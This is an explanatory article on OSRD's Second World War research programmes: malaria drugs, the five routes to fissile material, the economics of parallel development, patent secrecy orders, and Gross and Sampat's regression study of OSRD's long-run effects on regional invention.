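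The search for alternatives to the malaria drug atabrine produced chloroquine, which became a revolutionary treatment after the war but arrived too late to help during it. Researchers established in 1943 that atabrine was safe and effective, and MacArthur effectively ordered his troops to take it. Malaria cases had fallen sharply by 1944.

Malaria research received $5.5 million, or 22 percent of CMR's contract money, more than any of its other divisions. The Army never needed the alternatives to atabrine, but it was reasonable to look for them. Nobody knew in 1941 that atabrine would turn out to be safe, and if it had not, the Army would have had no other good replacement for quinine. The programme also included the research on atabrine itself, which gave commanders a reason to insist on the drug.

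### Five routes to a bomb

The NDRC's leaders also disagreed at first about whether uranium fission had any military use, so they asked a group of physicists who were not deeply involved in the research to review it. The group recommended a "strongly intensified effort" but warned that useful results would probably take years. Spending then tripled, though only to a few hundred thousand dollars. In October 1941 Bush told Roosevelt that the case for a bomb rested only on laboratory experiments and that nobody knew whether uranium could be separated at full scale, but Roosevelt told him to go ahead.

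A bomb needed a material whose atoms would split in a very fast chain reaction. One candidate was uranium-235, which makes up less than one percent of natural uranium and is very hard to separate from the rest. The other was plutonium, which forms when ordinary uranium absorbs neutrons inside a pile, an early nuclear reactor. By May 1942 researchers had five ways to make one or the other, which Baxter described as "five horses running neck and neck".

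| Route | Material | How it worked | Position by mid-1943 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaseous diffusion | Uranium-235 | Lighter gas molecules pass through a porous barrier slightly faster | Continued |
| Centrifuge | Uranium-235 | Spinning pushes heavier gas molecules outwards | Dropped |
| Electromagnetic | Uranium-235 | A magnet bends the paths of lighter atoms more sharply | Continued |
| Graphite pile | Plutonium | Graphite slows neutrons to keep the reaction going | Continued |
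| Heavy-water pile | Plutonium | Heavy water slows the neutrons instead | Dropped |

The scientists in charge proposed building pilot plants for all five methods before they had proved that any would work. They feared that Germany was also trying to make a bomb and that even a short delay could be disastrous. Bush and Conant sent the plan to the president and suggested that the Army do the construction.

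On 2 December 1942 the group at Chicago produced the first controlled chain reaction. Its experimental pile would have needed 70,000 years to make enough plutonium for one bomb, so a method that worked in the laboratory could still be too slow to be useful in a war. Researchers abandoned the centrifuge in the spring of 1943 and heavy water soon afterwards. On 1 May the Army took over OSRD's fission contracts.

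Gross and Sampat put the value of those contracts at $19 million, somewhat more than the Department of Energy's list of appropriations suggests but far less than the Army later spent. Comparing several methods was therefore cheap at the research stage, because dropping one did not mean abandoning a finished factory.

### When parallel development pays

If five independent routes each have a 30 percent chance of working, the chance that all five fail is 0.7⁵, or about 17 percent, so the chance that at least one works is about 83 percent. Funding all five costs up to five times as much as funding one, depending on how early managers can spot the failures and stop paying for them.

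Each extra route raises the chance of success by less than the one before it. The second adds 21 percentage points, but the fifth adds only 7. If every route costs the same, the first is worth funding when success is worth a little over three times the cost of a route, but the fifth only when success is worth about 14 times that cost. A weapon that might decide the war could easily be worth that much, but a small improvement to an existing device usually would not be.

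The alternative is to try the routes one at a time and stop when one works. This gives the same 83 percent chance of success and means paying for only 2.8 routes on average instead of five. But if each attempt takes a year, the answer might take five years. Parallel development is faster, so it makes most sense when a late success is worth little.

Funding rival designs also makes more sense when researchers learn little from a failed attempt that would help with the next one. Radar engineers learned a lot from each version of a set, so the NDRC had less reason to do so for radar.

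The 83 percent figure is too optimistic if the routes share a weakness. Suppose they all rely on the same untested assumption, which has a 60 percent chance of being right. If it is right, each route has a 50 percent chance of working, and if it is wrong, they all fail. Each route taken alone still has a 30 percent chance (0.6 × 0.5), but funding several now helps much less:

| Routes funded | Chance that at least one works, if independent | Chance with the shared assumption |
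|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 45% |
| 3 | 66% | 53% |
| 4 | 76% | 56% |
| 5 | 83% | 58% |

Even a hundred routes could not raise the last column above 60 percent. After the first two or three, the money would be better spent testing the assumption.

The rival approaches within OSRD's programmes shared weaknesses. All five fission routes would have been useless if nobody could turn the material into a working bomb. The malaria researchers screened compounds in animals before people, so they would have missed any drug that worked only in humans, however many compounds they tested. Rival routes can also compete for the same specialists, and the hope of synthetic penicillin may have discouraged companies from building plants for the natural drug.

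### How much did success depend on earlier science?

After the war, Bush argued for public funding of basic research partly on the grounds that OSRD had relied on existing knowledge. The timing of the main programmes supports him. The magnetron, the first evidence that penicillin worked, and atabrine all predated OSRD. The wartime search did produce chloroquine, but too late to be used in the war.

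Fission is a partial exception. Scientists had split uranium before the war, but the NDRC's first uranium contracts paid for measurements of the basic constants of fission. Gross and Sampat cite it as a case where OSRD supported fundamental research despite an uncertain timetable because the possible benefit was so large.

The pattern is weaker evidence for Bush's policy than it appears. He chose projects that he thought could be ready in time, so most of them were bound to use ideas that were already well developed. Some of the earlier knowledge also came from applied research. I.G. Farben, for example, developed atabrine because Germany needed a substitute for quinine.

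Daniel Sarewitz of Arizona State University wrote in The New Atlantis that Bush's claim that curiosity-driven research leads to new technology was a "bald-faced but beautiful lie". A later article in the magazine replied that the famous technologies of the Second World War grew out of long and unpredictable chains of discovery, and that a country needs undirected science as well as more practical work. OSRD's record shows that a crisis programme needs a stock of earlier knowledge, but not how much of that knowledge has to come from research with no practical aim.

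### Where the money went

OSRD chose the contractors who could get results fastest, and as a result most of its money went to a few universities.

| Contractor | Contract money | Share of OSRD total |
|---|---|---|
| MIT | $106.8 million | 23.1% |
| Caltech | $76.6 million | 16.6% |
| Harvard | $29.1 million | 6.3% |
| Columbia | $27.1 million | 5.9% |
| Ten largest university contractors | $284.0 million | 61.5% |
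| Ten largest industrial contractors | $57.8 million | 12.5% |

The largest industrial contractor, Western Electric, received only 3.3 percent. Massachusetts, California and New York together received 74 percent of the NDRC's contract money, and the top ten states received nearly 94 percent. CMR spread its money a little more widely, with 89 percent going to its top ten states.

The table makes the effort look more concentrated than it was. About 94 percent of MIT's money paid for the Radiation Laboratory, whose staff came from dozens of other institutions, and 95 percent of Caltech's paid for work on rockets and guided missiles. But the universities that lent scientists went without them for the length of the war, and the laboratories were at the host universities.

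*Crisis Innovation Policy from World War II to COVID-19* (Gross and Sampat, 2021) treats the choice between concentrated and distributed funding as one of the main tradeoffs in a crisis, along with how to manage the disruption to the research a country would otherwise have been doing.

### Research and training set aside

Patents are a rough measure of that disruption. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross 2022) reports that US patenting had fallen by nearly 50 percent by 1943, as resources moved from invention to war and military production. Gross's yearly counts of applications that later became patents fell less, from 40,739 in 1939 to 28,459 in 1943, or about 30 percent. The larger figure may compare the highest and lowest months.

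OSRD can be responsible for only part of either fall. The draft, shortages of materials and military orders would have reduced civilian invention even without OSRD. Some wartime research also went into technical reports instead of patents, so the drop in patents overstates the drop in research. By 1945 the yearly patent count had recovered to 36,363.

Patent counts also leave out students who did not become scientists, or who became scientists late. In 1945, DuBridge argued for keeping the Radiation Laboratory open partly because of training. He warned that if its young men entered the Army late, they would also leave it late, and their scientific training would stop just when the country badly needed scientists. He had an obvious interest in making this argument, and he was describing only one laboratory.

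Gross and Sampat think the war trained a generation of researchers and research managers. A physics student who joined the Radiation Laboratory may have learned more about microwaves there than in a doctoral programme, but a student whose professor had left to work there got no such benefit.

Trained people were scarce, so government research groups competed for them. Bush's June 1940 plan promised that the NDRC would supplement military research and not replace it, and he repeated this to the service secretaries to limit jealousy. The promise did not satisfy the Naval Research Laboratory, which had done much of the early American work on radio detection. The competition for staff and influence continued even after Bush found allies elsewhere in the Navy.

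OSRD's divisions fought over projects too. One division was responsible for aiming guns and another for radar, so both had a claim to radar that aimed guns. They settled at least one dispute by working jointly, and Bush settled another by decree. Military liaison officers also changed often, so researchers had to keep explaining their work to new people, a problem OSRD never fully solved.

### Patent secrecy

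Secrecy also did harm, and the evidence for this is better. A law of 1 July 1940 allowed the US Patent Office to order inventors to keep their applications secret, and to withhold their patents for as long as disclosure might harm public safety or defence. Staff from four agencies, including OSRD, reviewed the applications. One agency's recommendation was enough to impose secrecy, but all four had to agree before the Patent Office could lift it. Inventors could not appeal, and from 1941 anyone who disclosed a secret invention risked up to two years in prison and a $10,000 fine.

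The Patent Office issued about 11,200 secrecy orders during the war, roughly one for every 25 patents filed. In the peak year, 61 percent of filings in radar's patent class received orders. On 30 November 1945 the Office cancelled nearly all the orders at once. Fewer than 800 remained at year's end, most of them on nuclear energy.

Gross used this sudden end to study how secrecy affects invention. He found 8,475 of the secret applications in the reviewing agencies' records, and 6,353 of them had become patents by 1979. He left out the Manhattan Project, whose patents mostly stayed secret. His comparison group was 13,131 patents that the agencies had considered for secrecy but left open.

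He first examined companies and other patent holders that had patented before 1940 and received at least one secrecy order. He compared how their patenting changed after the war, depending on the share of their wartime applications that became secret. In 1946–50, a company with all its applications in a field under secrecy was 27 percentage points less likely to patent anything in that field than a company with almost none. The estimated drop for a company with half its applications secret was about 14 points. The effect was still 25 points in 1956–60. The gap probably did not exist before the war, since these companies did not differ significantly in the late 1930s.

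Most of the harm fell on companies outside the war programme. Those without OSRD contracts were about 40 percentage points less likely to patent in the field in 1946–50, and those with fewer than 20 prewar patents were 67 points less likely. Gross found no significant effect on OSRD's contractors, which had the government as a customer and could ask for permission to show a secret invention to military suppliers.

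Secrecy also seems to have kept products off the market. Gross searched five editions of the chemical company Du Pont's catalogue for 572 new chemical terms from wartime patents. Almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 editions, compared with about 10 percent of the other terms. By 1949 there was no significant difference.

He then asked whether secrecy held back later inventors. He could not simply compare secret and open patents, because the reviewers had chosen more important inventions for secrecy, and other patents cite those more often anyway. Instead he relied on the longer secrecy of applications from early in the war. A secret application from 1940 took about two and a half years longer to become a patent than an open one in the same field, but by 1945 the delay was no longer significant.

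Among patents from outside OSRD's programme, secret ones filed in 1945 were nearly 15 percent more likely to receive a later citation than secret ones filed in 1940, after controlling for field and year. There was no similar difference among patents that the agencies had considered making secret but left open. The difference was clearest in citations from inventions filed three or four years later, and then it faded. Gross concludes that secrecy prevented a generation of follow-up inventions but did not permanently suppress the original ideas.

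Patent records cannot show whether companies did less research or merely patented less of it. Gross leans towards less research, because the effect was stronger among small companies, which would have found it harder than large ones to protect inventions as trade secrets. The loss to the whole economy is also uncertain, because the fields with the most secrecy grew quickly both before and after the war.

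The secrecy orders apparently kept technology out of public view. Gross found that words from secret patents, such as "radar" and "fission", became much more common in books and other patents only after 1945. But other wartime security rules were also in force, so the secrecy orders may be only part of the reason.

### Did Bush's methods backfire?

In *The Counterproductive Management of Science in the Second World War*, Owens argues that the methods that let Bush mobilize quickly later defeated his own plans for peacetime. Despite its title, the paper does not claim that OSRD's war research failed.

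Owens starts with the political views of Bush and his colleagues, who distrusted large government. They favoured what historians call associationalism, an approach from earlier decades in which government relied on voluntary cooperation with private institutions. In a 1947 letter to Jewett, Bush complained about the New Deal urge for "a great bureaucratic organization controlling everything in sight".

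According to Owens, this outlook lay behind OSRD's reliance on private contractors. Using existing laboratories and staff saved the government a great deal of time, but it also encouraged arrangements between public agencies and private institutions to multiply without control. Bush had wanted civilians to oversee military research as a single programme, and in December 1945 he warned against "an uncoordinated scramble between services". By the start of 1946, about a quarter of the programme OSRD had at the end of the war had moved to the military, two-thirds of it to the Navy.

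Bush's letters support Owens's account of Bush's political views, but they do not show that contracting was a mistake in 1940, when the alternative was for the government to build and staff new laboratories quickly. Owens compares OSRD with the War Industries Board, which also relied on private elites when it tried to organize American industry in the First World War. He writes that OSRD did better because it started a year and a half before the country entered the war, could sign contracts instead of only giving advice, and had more research capacity to call on. This comparison limits how much credit Bush's management deserves, but it also suggests that contracting was a strength.

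The link between OSRD's contracts and the disorder that followed is the weakest part of the argument. Gross and Sampat point out that Congress spent five years debating Bush's proposal for a single research foundation while other agencies filled the gap. That delay could have scattered research among them whatever kind of contract OSRD had used. Science History Institute's *The Rise and Fall of Vannevar Bush* adds that Bush lost influence after the war, when he and President Harry Truman did not work well together. Owens concedes in his notes that huge federal spending eventually blurred the difference between contracts and grants, which suggests the amount of money mattered more than its form.

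Owens is more convincing on a narrower point. In 1944 the Bureau of the Budget, the president's budget office, attributed OSRD's success largely to its "independent status". But OSRD was a temporary agency whose director, Bush, reported to the president. The Army and Navy could take over its research without keeping the civilian control Bush had exercised over it.

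## Did places that did wartime research invent more afterwards?

Inventors in some of the places where OSRD's contractors worked filed far more patents in the decades after the war than before it. The best-known example is Middlesex County, Massachusetts, which includes Cambridge, where MIT ran the Radiation Laboratory and Harvard ran the Radio Research Laboratory. Gross and Sampat use the county as their leading example in *America, Jump-Started* (*American Economic Review*, 2023), which they believe is the first statistical study of OSRD's long-run effects.

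The Boston area was not a centre of electronics before the war. Inventors in Middlesex County filed more patents a year than those in the state's other large counties, but the trend was much the same as elsewhere. Annual filings there roughly doubled in the mid-1940s because of OSRD's research, then fell back to about their prewar level. They began to climb again in the early 1950s and by the mid-1960s were twice their prewar level.

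Patenting changed much more in communications, the field that includes microwave radar. It rose nearly thirtyfold during the war, then fell, and by 1965 was more than ten times its prewar level.

Most of the extra wartime patenting stopped when OSRD's temporary laboratories closed. The growth of the 1950s must therefore have had some other immediate source, even if the war helped make it possible.

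Middlesex County alone is weak evidence, because it already had MIT and Harvard and might have grown without OSRD. Gross and Sampat therefore compared hundreds of combinations of place and field.

### Measuring wartime research

Gross and Sampat measured OSRD's activity using the 3,137 patented inventions it funded. These include the patents in OSRD's own records, 388 from a list of Manhattan Project patents, 8 from the Army's legal office and 104 that grew out of an earlier OSRD application. They linked these patents to data on US patents granted between 1920 and 1979, which gave each patent's filing date, field of technology and inventor's location.

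Locating the patents was the hardest part, because for those from before 1976 the location appears only in the printed text. Three research teams had used computers to extract it, but Gross and Sampat report in an appendix to their 2022 draft that any two of the teams' datasets matched on only about 80 percent of patents. They kept a patent only if at least two datasets gave the same location, which was true of about nine in ten. When they checked samples by hand, more than 90 percent of these locations were correct.

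The unit of comparison is a technology cluster, meaning one county combined with one field, such as communications in Middlesex. Each cluster's OSRD rate is the share of its patents filed from 1941 to 1948 that OSRD funded.

| County | Field | OSRD patents, 1941–48 | OSRD rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alameda, California | Nuclear and X-rays | 56 | 68.3% |
| Middlesex, Massachusetts | Communications | 216 | 45.5% |
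| Cook, Illinois | Nuclear and X-rays | 41 | 28.9% |
| Monroe, New York | Measuring and testing | 22 | 20.0% |
| Essex, New Jersey | Communications | 31 | 6.8% |
| Los Angeles, California | Measuring and testing | 9 | 3.5% |

The OSRD share of a place's patents is more useful here than the number of OSRD patents because some places file many patents in every period. Essex County, New Jersey, had 139 OSRD patents in all fields, the second-highest total in the country, but they made up only 2.5 percent of its patents, compared with 12.3 percent in Middlesex. Gross and Sampat found similar results when they instead used the number of OSRD patents and allowed for each cluster's total patenting in the 1940s.

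The OSRD rate still gives more weight to contractors that patented a lot. California received 21 percent of OSRD's contract money but produced 9 percent of its patents, while New Jersey received less than 3 percent of the money and produced 18 percent of the patents. The study therefore gives Caltech's rocket research less weight than its share of the spending, and gives medical research almost none.

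### The regression

A regression is a statistical method that estimates how one quantity changes with another while holding other things constant. In simplified notation, the main equation is:

ln P(i,c,t) = β(t) × ln R(i,c) + α(i,c) + δ(t) + ε(i,c,t)

Here "ln" is the natural logarithm, *i* is a county, *c* is a field and *t* is a year from 1930 to 1970. The terms are:

- **P(i,c,t)** is the number of patents that inventors in the cluster filed in that year.
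- **R(i,c)** is the cluster's OSRD rate, which is the same in every year.
- **β(t)** is the estimate that matters. There is one for each year from 1931 to 1970, and it measures how much more patenting had grown since 1930 in clusters with a high OSRD rate than in clusters with a low one.
- **α(i,c)** is the cluster effect, a fixed number for each cluster. It removes lasting differences in size, such as the fact that Middlesex always filed more patents than a rural county.
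- **δ(t)** is the year effect, which removes changes that affected all clusters alike, such as a national fall in patenting during the war.
- **ε(i,c,t)** is whatever the other terms do not explain.

Suppose β(1970) is 0.3, and OSRD funded 10 percent of the wartime patents in one cluster and 5 percent in another. The first cluster's rate is twice the second's, so the equation predicts that its ratio of 1970 to 1930 patenting is 2^0.3, or about 1.23, times the second's. If patenting in the second cluster doubled, patenting in the first would be about 2.5 times its 1930 level.

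Zero has no logarithm, so this equation leaves out every cluster without an OSRD patent. It compares heavily funded clusters with lightly funded ones, using about 23,000 observations, each for one cluster in one year, which means there were at least 560 clusters. In a second version, Gross and Sampat sorted the funded clusters into four groups by OSRD rate and compared each group with clusters that had no OSRD patents.

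The equation cannot measure OSRD's effect on each cluster in isolation. If an inventor moved from a lightly funded cluster to a heavily funded one, patents would fall in the first and rise in the second, and the gap between them would widen by more than the second cluster gained. Gross and Sampat acknowledge this and describe their estimates as showing how much the gap between clusters widened, which is different from how much the whole country gained.

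### Parallel trends before 1940

β(t) stayed close to zero until 1940, so heavily and lightly funded clusters had been growing at about the same rate. Economists call this pattern parallel trends. It makes the comparison much more credible because it rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that OSRD chose places that were already pulling ahead.

But parallel trends cannot show what would have happened after 1940 without OSRD. A university might have hired excellent physicists in the 1930s whose work had not yet led to patents. The Depression could also have hidden a place's potential by discouraging companies from investing in new products. The trends also cannot rule out effects from other wartime changes in the same clusters, such as large military orders.

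### How much more did they invent?

By 1970 the most heavily funded clusters filed 40 to 50 percent more patents a year than clusters with no OSRD patents. In the main equation, doubling the OSRD rate was associated with 20 percent more patenting by 1960 and 30 percent by 1970. The gap opened during the war, narrowed when it ended, and then widened steadily from the 1950s. When Gross and Sampat removed OSRD's own patents from the count, the wartime increase largely disappeared but the later growth remained.

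The "doubling" figures need some care. In the notes to several of their tables, the two economists read a coefficient directly as the percentage effect of doubling the OSRD rate. For patents with no government funding in 1965–70, the coefficient is 0.221, which on this reading means 22 percent. But doubling a number raises its natural logarithm by 0.693, not by 1. The correct sum is:

0.221 × 0.693 = 0.153, and e^0.153 = 1.166

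A doubling of the OSRD rate therefore went with about 17 percent more patents. The article does not explain the other reading, which may come from the common shortcut of treating a coefficient as a percentage. The shortcut works well for small changes in the rate but not for a doubling.

The next table applies the correct sum to the coefficients for patents without government funding. Each period is compared with 1930–34.

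| Period | Coefficient | Standard error | Effect of doubling the OSRD rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1935–39 | −0.006 | 0.012 | −0.4% |
| 1940–44 | −0.003 | 0.018 | −0.2% |
| 1945–49 | 0.026 | 0.026 | +1.8% |
| 1950–54 | 0.084 | 0.030 | +6.0% |
| 1955–59 | 0.133 | 0.036 | +9.7% |
| 1960–64 | 0.193 | 0.042 | +14.3% |
| 1965–70 | 0.221 | 0.046 | +16.6% |

The standard error for 1965–70 implies a 95 percent confidence interval of about 9 to 24 percent, so the effect is clearly above zero but its size is uncertain. The number of extra patents was small in most places. A typical cluster in this sample filed seven or eight patents without government funding in an average year, so a 17 percent increase is only about one extra patent a year.

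The 20 and 30 percent figures cover all patents, including those the government funded, and the article shows the coefficients behind them only in a graph. If the economists used the same shortcut for these figures, the correct ones are about 15 percent by 1960 and 23 percent by 1970. The correction shrinks the estimates by about a quarter but does not change their direction or statistical significance.

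The 40 to 50 percent figure in the article's introduction and conclusion is also somewhat doubtful. Elsewhere, Gross and Sampat put the gap between the top quarter of funded clusters and unfunded clusters at 60 percent. The same shortcut, reading coefficients directly as percentages, might explain the difference. In a comparison between two groups, coefficients of 0.4 to 0.5 correspond to gaps of 49 to 65 percent, so the shortcut would make the effect look too small. The 40 to 50 percent range is the safer one to use.

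The pattern held up when they changed the method in several ways. It was similar when they:

- weighted patents by how often later patents cited them;
- measured patents per person, which suggests that the growth did not come only from a rising population;
- left out one state at a time, so Massachusetts alone cannot account for it;
- included years in which a cluster had no patents;
- replaced counties with larger areas built around cities.

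### Which places and fields gained?

Gross and Sampat divided counties by how many patents they had produced in the 1930s. A higher OSRD rate led to faster growth after the war only in the top 5 percent. Before 1940, the clusters in those counties that later received more funding had not been growing any faster than the others.

OSRD seems to have accelerated growth in established centres of invention, with no sign that it created new ones elsewhere. Middlesex, for example, was new to electronics but already had many inventors and two leading universities. OSRD's effect was about twice as large in places with a leading university, but still substantial in places without one.

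Besides Middlesex, the economists point to central New Jersey and the New York area, where OSRD funded research in communications and electronics and where patenting later grew. They are more cautious about Santa Clara, California, the heart of Silicon Valley, because they think its growth had more to do with what happened after the war. It is not clear why Silicon Valley later pulled so far ahead of central New Jersey.

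The effect came mainly from electrical and electronic technology, where Gross and Sampat estimate a 40 percent increase in cluster patenting by 1970. This group includes lighting, electrical devices, measuring instruments, and nuclear and X-ray technology. Communications, the field where Middlesex grew most dramatically, belongs to a separate group with a smaller overall effect.

Counties that received funding in one field also tended to see some growth in other fields, especially closely related ones. The effect was largest in the funded field itself, even after the economists accounted for funding in related fields.

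Patenting in the least heavily funded clusters declined after the war compared with clusters that had no OSRD patents. A little research money is unlikely to have directly harmed the lightly funded clusters. Gross and Sampat suggest that invention moved from them to the heavily funded ones.

Another possibility is that counties with low OSRD rates were often large, old industrial centres. OSRD funded 121 patents in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, but these were only 0.7 percent of the county's patents. People and businesses were leaving many city centres in these decades, so these counties might have fallen behind whatever OSRD did. If so, part of the gap in the main equation reflects the decline of old industrial centres rather than the growth of new clusters.

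### Did OSRD cause the growth?

Attributing the faster growth to OSRD requires assuming that the clusters it funded heavily would not have grown faster anyway. Gross and Sampat argue that OSRD chose its projects for their immediate military use, with little regard for their commercial promise after the war. The fields it chose were unusual. Radar accounted for 6.6 percent of its patents, compared with 0.2 percent of all patents in 1933–40, and nuclear energy for 4.0 percent, compared with 0.1 percent. Irvin Stewart, OSRD's executive secretary, wrote that "subjects of minor importance in peacetime become of controlling importance in war".

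The argument is persuasive about OSRD's motives but does not settle whether OSRD caused the later growth in invention. Bush also wanted projects to be finished in time for use in the war, so he favoured technologies that were ready to be developed. Some of these, including microwave electronics, might have grown rapidly after the war even without OSRD.

Gross and Sampat reply that OSRD pushed most of its technologies far beyond what anyone had thought possible. Part of their evidence is a statement in MIT's 1946 account of the Radiation Laboratory that the radar project "advanced knowledge in its field by 25 years", but MIT had an interest in making the work look impressive.

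The main equation also uses the same year effects for every field. If inventors across the country turned to electronics after the war, clusters with high OSRD rates would seem to grow because of OSRD when they were following a national trend. The results for separate groups of fields partly address this by comparing electrical clusters with other electrical clusters. But nuclear and X-ray technology is in the same group as lighting, and the two could have grown at very different rates nationally.

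OSRD's choice of places is a greater concern, because it looked for contractors who could get results fastest. MIT won the Radiation Laboratory partly because of its microwave researchers, whose skills could have led to new companies after the war even without OSRD. But the nearby airport and sea also helped MIT win, and they had little to do with Boston's prospects in electronics. In their 2022 draft, Gross and Sampat add that Bush's and Compton's ties to MIT may have influenced the choice. Luck and personal connections therefore probably helped decide where the radar money went.

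Strong places were not growing faster than others before the war, which helps with this problem. The 2022 draft also argues that the comparison can work even if OSRD chose strong places, as long as its choice of fields was unrelated to how fast those fields would later grow. This requires that military planners did not favour technologies that were about to grow quickly anyway.

### War production

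OSRD's research was only one of the things that changed in these clusters during the war. The Army and Navy also placed huge orders for equipment. Orders for radar alone came to about $3 billion, several times what OSRD spent on all its research. A company that built radar sets would have learned much from the work, and might have spent its profits on more research. If OSRD's research and the military's orders went to the same places, the regression's estimate of OSRD's effect could include the effect of the orders.

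Gross and Sampat test this possibility in an appendix to their article and conclude that the evidence is against it. They also cite the economists Andy Garin and Jonathan Rothbaum, who found that counties where the government paid for wartime factories had higher manufacturing employment and incomes for decades. OSRD's contractors generally worked elsewhere. The government tended to put factories far from crowded cities, partly for security, while OSRD's research took place mostly in cities, where the researchers were. This makes it less likely that the new factories explain the results, but it does not rule out an effect from military orders placed with existing companies in cities.

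If military orders had led suppliers to do more research of their own, patents without government funding should have increased during the war in the clusters that OSRD funded. The estimated coefficient for 1940–44 is almost exactly zero, and the one for 1945–49 is too small to distinguish from zero. But suppliers were short of staff, and some may have put off their own research until after the war. The delay could have been longer if they learned new manufacturing skills first and invented new products later.

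Military spending after 1945 could also explain some of the growth from the early 1950s, which coincided with the Cold War expansion of defence research. Gross and Sampat find a similar effect in clusters with little government-funded patenting after the war, which is evidence against postwar research money as the main explanation. This comparison does not directly test the effect of military purchases of finished equipment.

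Other economists have published little about these weaknesses. As of January 2026, the bibliographic database IDEAS listed dozens of works citing Gross and Sampat's study, but none had a title suggesting a comment or reanalysis. The most closely related is a 2025 article by Taylor Jaworski and Dongkyu Yang on whether war mobilization as a whole caused regional and national growth. *Data and Code for: America, Jump-Started* (2023) contains the files needed to reproduce Gross and Sampat's tables and graphs.

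## Why did the effect last, and did the whole country gain?

OSRD stopped paying for research soon after the war, but the gap between the clusters it had funded most heavily and the rest was still widening in 1970. To find out why the effect grew instead of fading as the wartime inventions aged, Gross and Sampat sorted later patents into groups, such as those owned by OSRD's contractors, and ran their regression on each group. It is harder to tell whether the whole country gained, because the regression only compares places with one another.

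### Follow-on inventions and OSRD's contractors

The growth in patenting in heavily funded clusters came entirely from patents that cited no OSRD patent. A patent lists earlier patents that bear on the same technology, so this is evidence against the simplest explanation for the lasting effect, that later inventors built directly on wartime inventions.

This result excludes only the follow-on work that can be traced through patent citations. Two-thirds of the inventions that OSRD's contractors reported never became patents, and contractors put much of what they learned into technical reports. An engineer who used a Radiation Laboratory report to design a microwave receiver in 1955 might have had no OSRD patent to cite.

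The effect may also have lasted because OSRD's contractors kept inventing with the skills they had gained. Gross and Sampat found that most of the growth in patents came from outside the group of firms that had produced an OSRD patent. But those outside the group include contractors whose war work led to no patents, and any company that a contractor's former engineers started.

The two economists also checked individual inventors by matching staff of the Radiation Laboratory and Harvard's Radio Research Laboratory to patents by hand. They report the same pattern but do not show the figures. These people probably did not account for much of the growth by 1970, when many were near the end of their careers.

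### Government money and universities

Continued government funding does not seem to explain why the effect lasted. The government did spend heavily on defence research in the Cold War, often where OSRD had been active. But Gross and Sampat's estimates did not change when they controlled for the share of each cluster's postwar patents that the government funded, and they found a similar effect where that share was low.

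These checks are useful, but OSRD's work may have led to the postwar funding, since the military had reason to place contracts where it already knew the researchers. If so, controlling for that funding can distort the estimate of OSRD's effect.

Government-funded patenting grew about as fast as private patenting in the clusters OSRD had funded. By 1965–70, doubling the OSRD rate went with about 16 percent more government-funded patents and 17 percent more private ones. Defence research accounted for all of the growth in government-funded patents. Private companies whose own patents had no government funding could still have hired people from nearby defence laboratories or learned from their work. The evidence therefore shows that a cluster could grow without unusually heavy government funding, but not that the clusters would have grown as they did without the Cold War.

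Universities seem to have strengthened the effect but not caused it. Gross and Sampat's estimates did not change when they controlled for the presence of a leading university, but OSRD's effect was about twice as large near one. This held whether they defined leading universities as the top 20 or top 50 by doctorates in the physical and biological sciences, or used an older list of 40. However, the doctorate rankings count degrees awarded between 1950 and 1969, so a university could have entered them because its war work helped it grow.

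### Agglomeration

The remaining explanation is agglomeration, the tendency of firms and inventors to gather near others in their field. Economists usually give three reasons for it. Nearby firms can share things that none could afford alone, such as a research university. Firms and suitable workers can find each other more easily. People also learn from neighbours who work on similar problems. If these benefits are large enough, a temporary increase in research can start growth that continues by itself.

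Gross and Sampat looked for signs of this in firms' patents. The table shows how much more firms patented when a cluster's OSRD rate was twice as high, with the published coefficients converted as they were for the main results.

| Firms filing the patents | 1960–64 | 1965–70 |
|---|---|---|
| All firms | +12% | +14% |
| Had patented in this county and field | +10% | +13% |
| Had patented in this county, but only in other fields | +8% | +7% |
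| Had patented in this field, but only in other counties | +7% | +3% |
| Had patented only in other counties and other fields | +1% | 0% |
| Had never patented | +6% | +6% |

Established local firms grew the most. Newcomers also contributed, including local companies that entered the field and companies that had never patented before. Firms from other counties moved in, but by the late 1960s their increase was too small to distinguish from zero. The number of firms filing patents also rose.

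Each row leaves out years in which a cluster had no patents of that kind, because zero has no logarithm. The table therefore shows how patenting by newcomers grew in years when there was some, but gives little evidence about what led to a cluster's first such patent.

Inventors in heavily funded clusters also cited local patents more often. On average, about 4 percent of a patent's citations were to earlier patents from the same county and field. By the late 1960s, a doubling of the OSRD rate was associated with an increase of about 0.4 percentage points in that share. Economists often treat citations as evidence that knowledge has passed between inventors. But a growing cluster also has more local patents to cite, so the share could rise somewhat even if neighbours learned nothing from each other.

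The largest filer in a cluster also became less dominant. On average, it held 65 percent of the cluster's patents in a given year, and doubling the OSRD rate was associated with a fall of about 4 percentage points in that share by 1965–70. Gross and Sampat describe the change as company towns acquiring a wider range of researchers. Part of the decline may be arithmetic, since most of these clusters were small. When a cluster files one patent a year, its largest filer holds 100 percent, and almost any growth reduces that share.

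The data do not track workers from one employer to another, so they provide no direct evidence on hiring, which is central to most accounts of agglomeration. The available evidence fits agglomeration well, but it would also fit a cluster that started growing for some other reason, such as military orders that made an area prosperous and attracted new firms. Agglomeration is therefore a good explanation of how the growth continued, but the claim that OSRD started it still depends on the parallel trends before 1940.

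### Growth or relocation?

Agglomeration makes it harder to say what the country gained, because a cluster can grow by drawing firms from elsewhere. Suppose two clusters each file 100 patents a year, and one of them then receives a large OSRD programme. If it rises to 120 while the other stays at 100, the gap is 20 percent and the country has 20 more patents. If it rises to 109 while the other falls to 91, the gap is still about 20 percent, but the country has no more patents than before. A regression comparing the two clusters would give about the same estimate in both cases.

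Some evidence suggests that invention moved from lightly funded places to heavily funded ones. Lightly funded clusters declined after the war, and the table shows that firms from other counties filed more patents in heavily funded places. Gross and Sampat think Senator Kilgore was right to worry that OSRD's reliance on elite institutions would concentrate invention.

Relocation is probably not the whole explanation, however, because firms from other counties accounted for a modest part of the growth in the table, and local firms for more. But those local firms could have drawn inventors away from other places, which the patent data do not show.

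### The comparison with other countries

To look beyond relocation inside the United States, Gross and Sampat compared American patenting with patenting in Britain and France. They grouped technology fields by the share of American patents that OSRD funded in 1941–48. For each country, they calculated how much faster patenting grew in each group than in fields with no OSRD patents, and then compared the results. The data cover 1930 to 1970, excluding the war years.

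In the most heavily funded fields, patenting at the US patent office grew over 50 percent more than at the British and French offices. The difference was smaller in less heavily funded fields. Before the war, the trends had been parallel.

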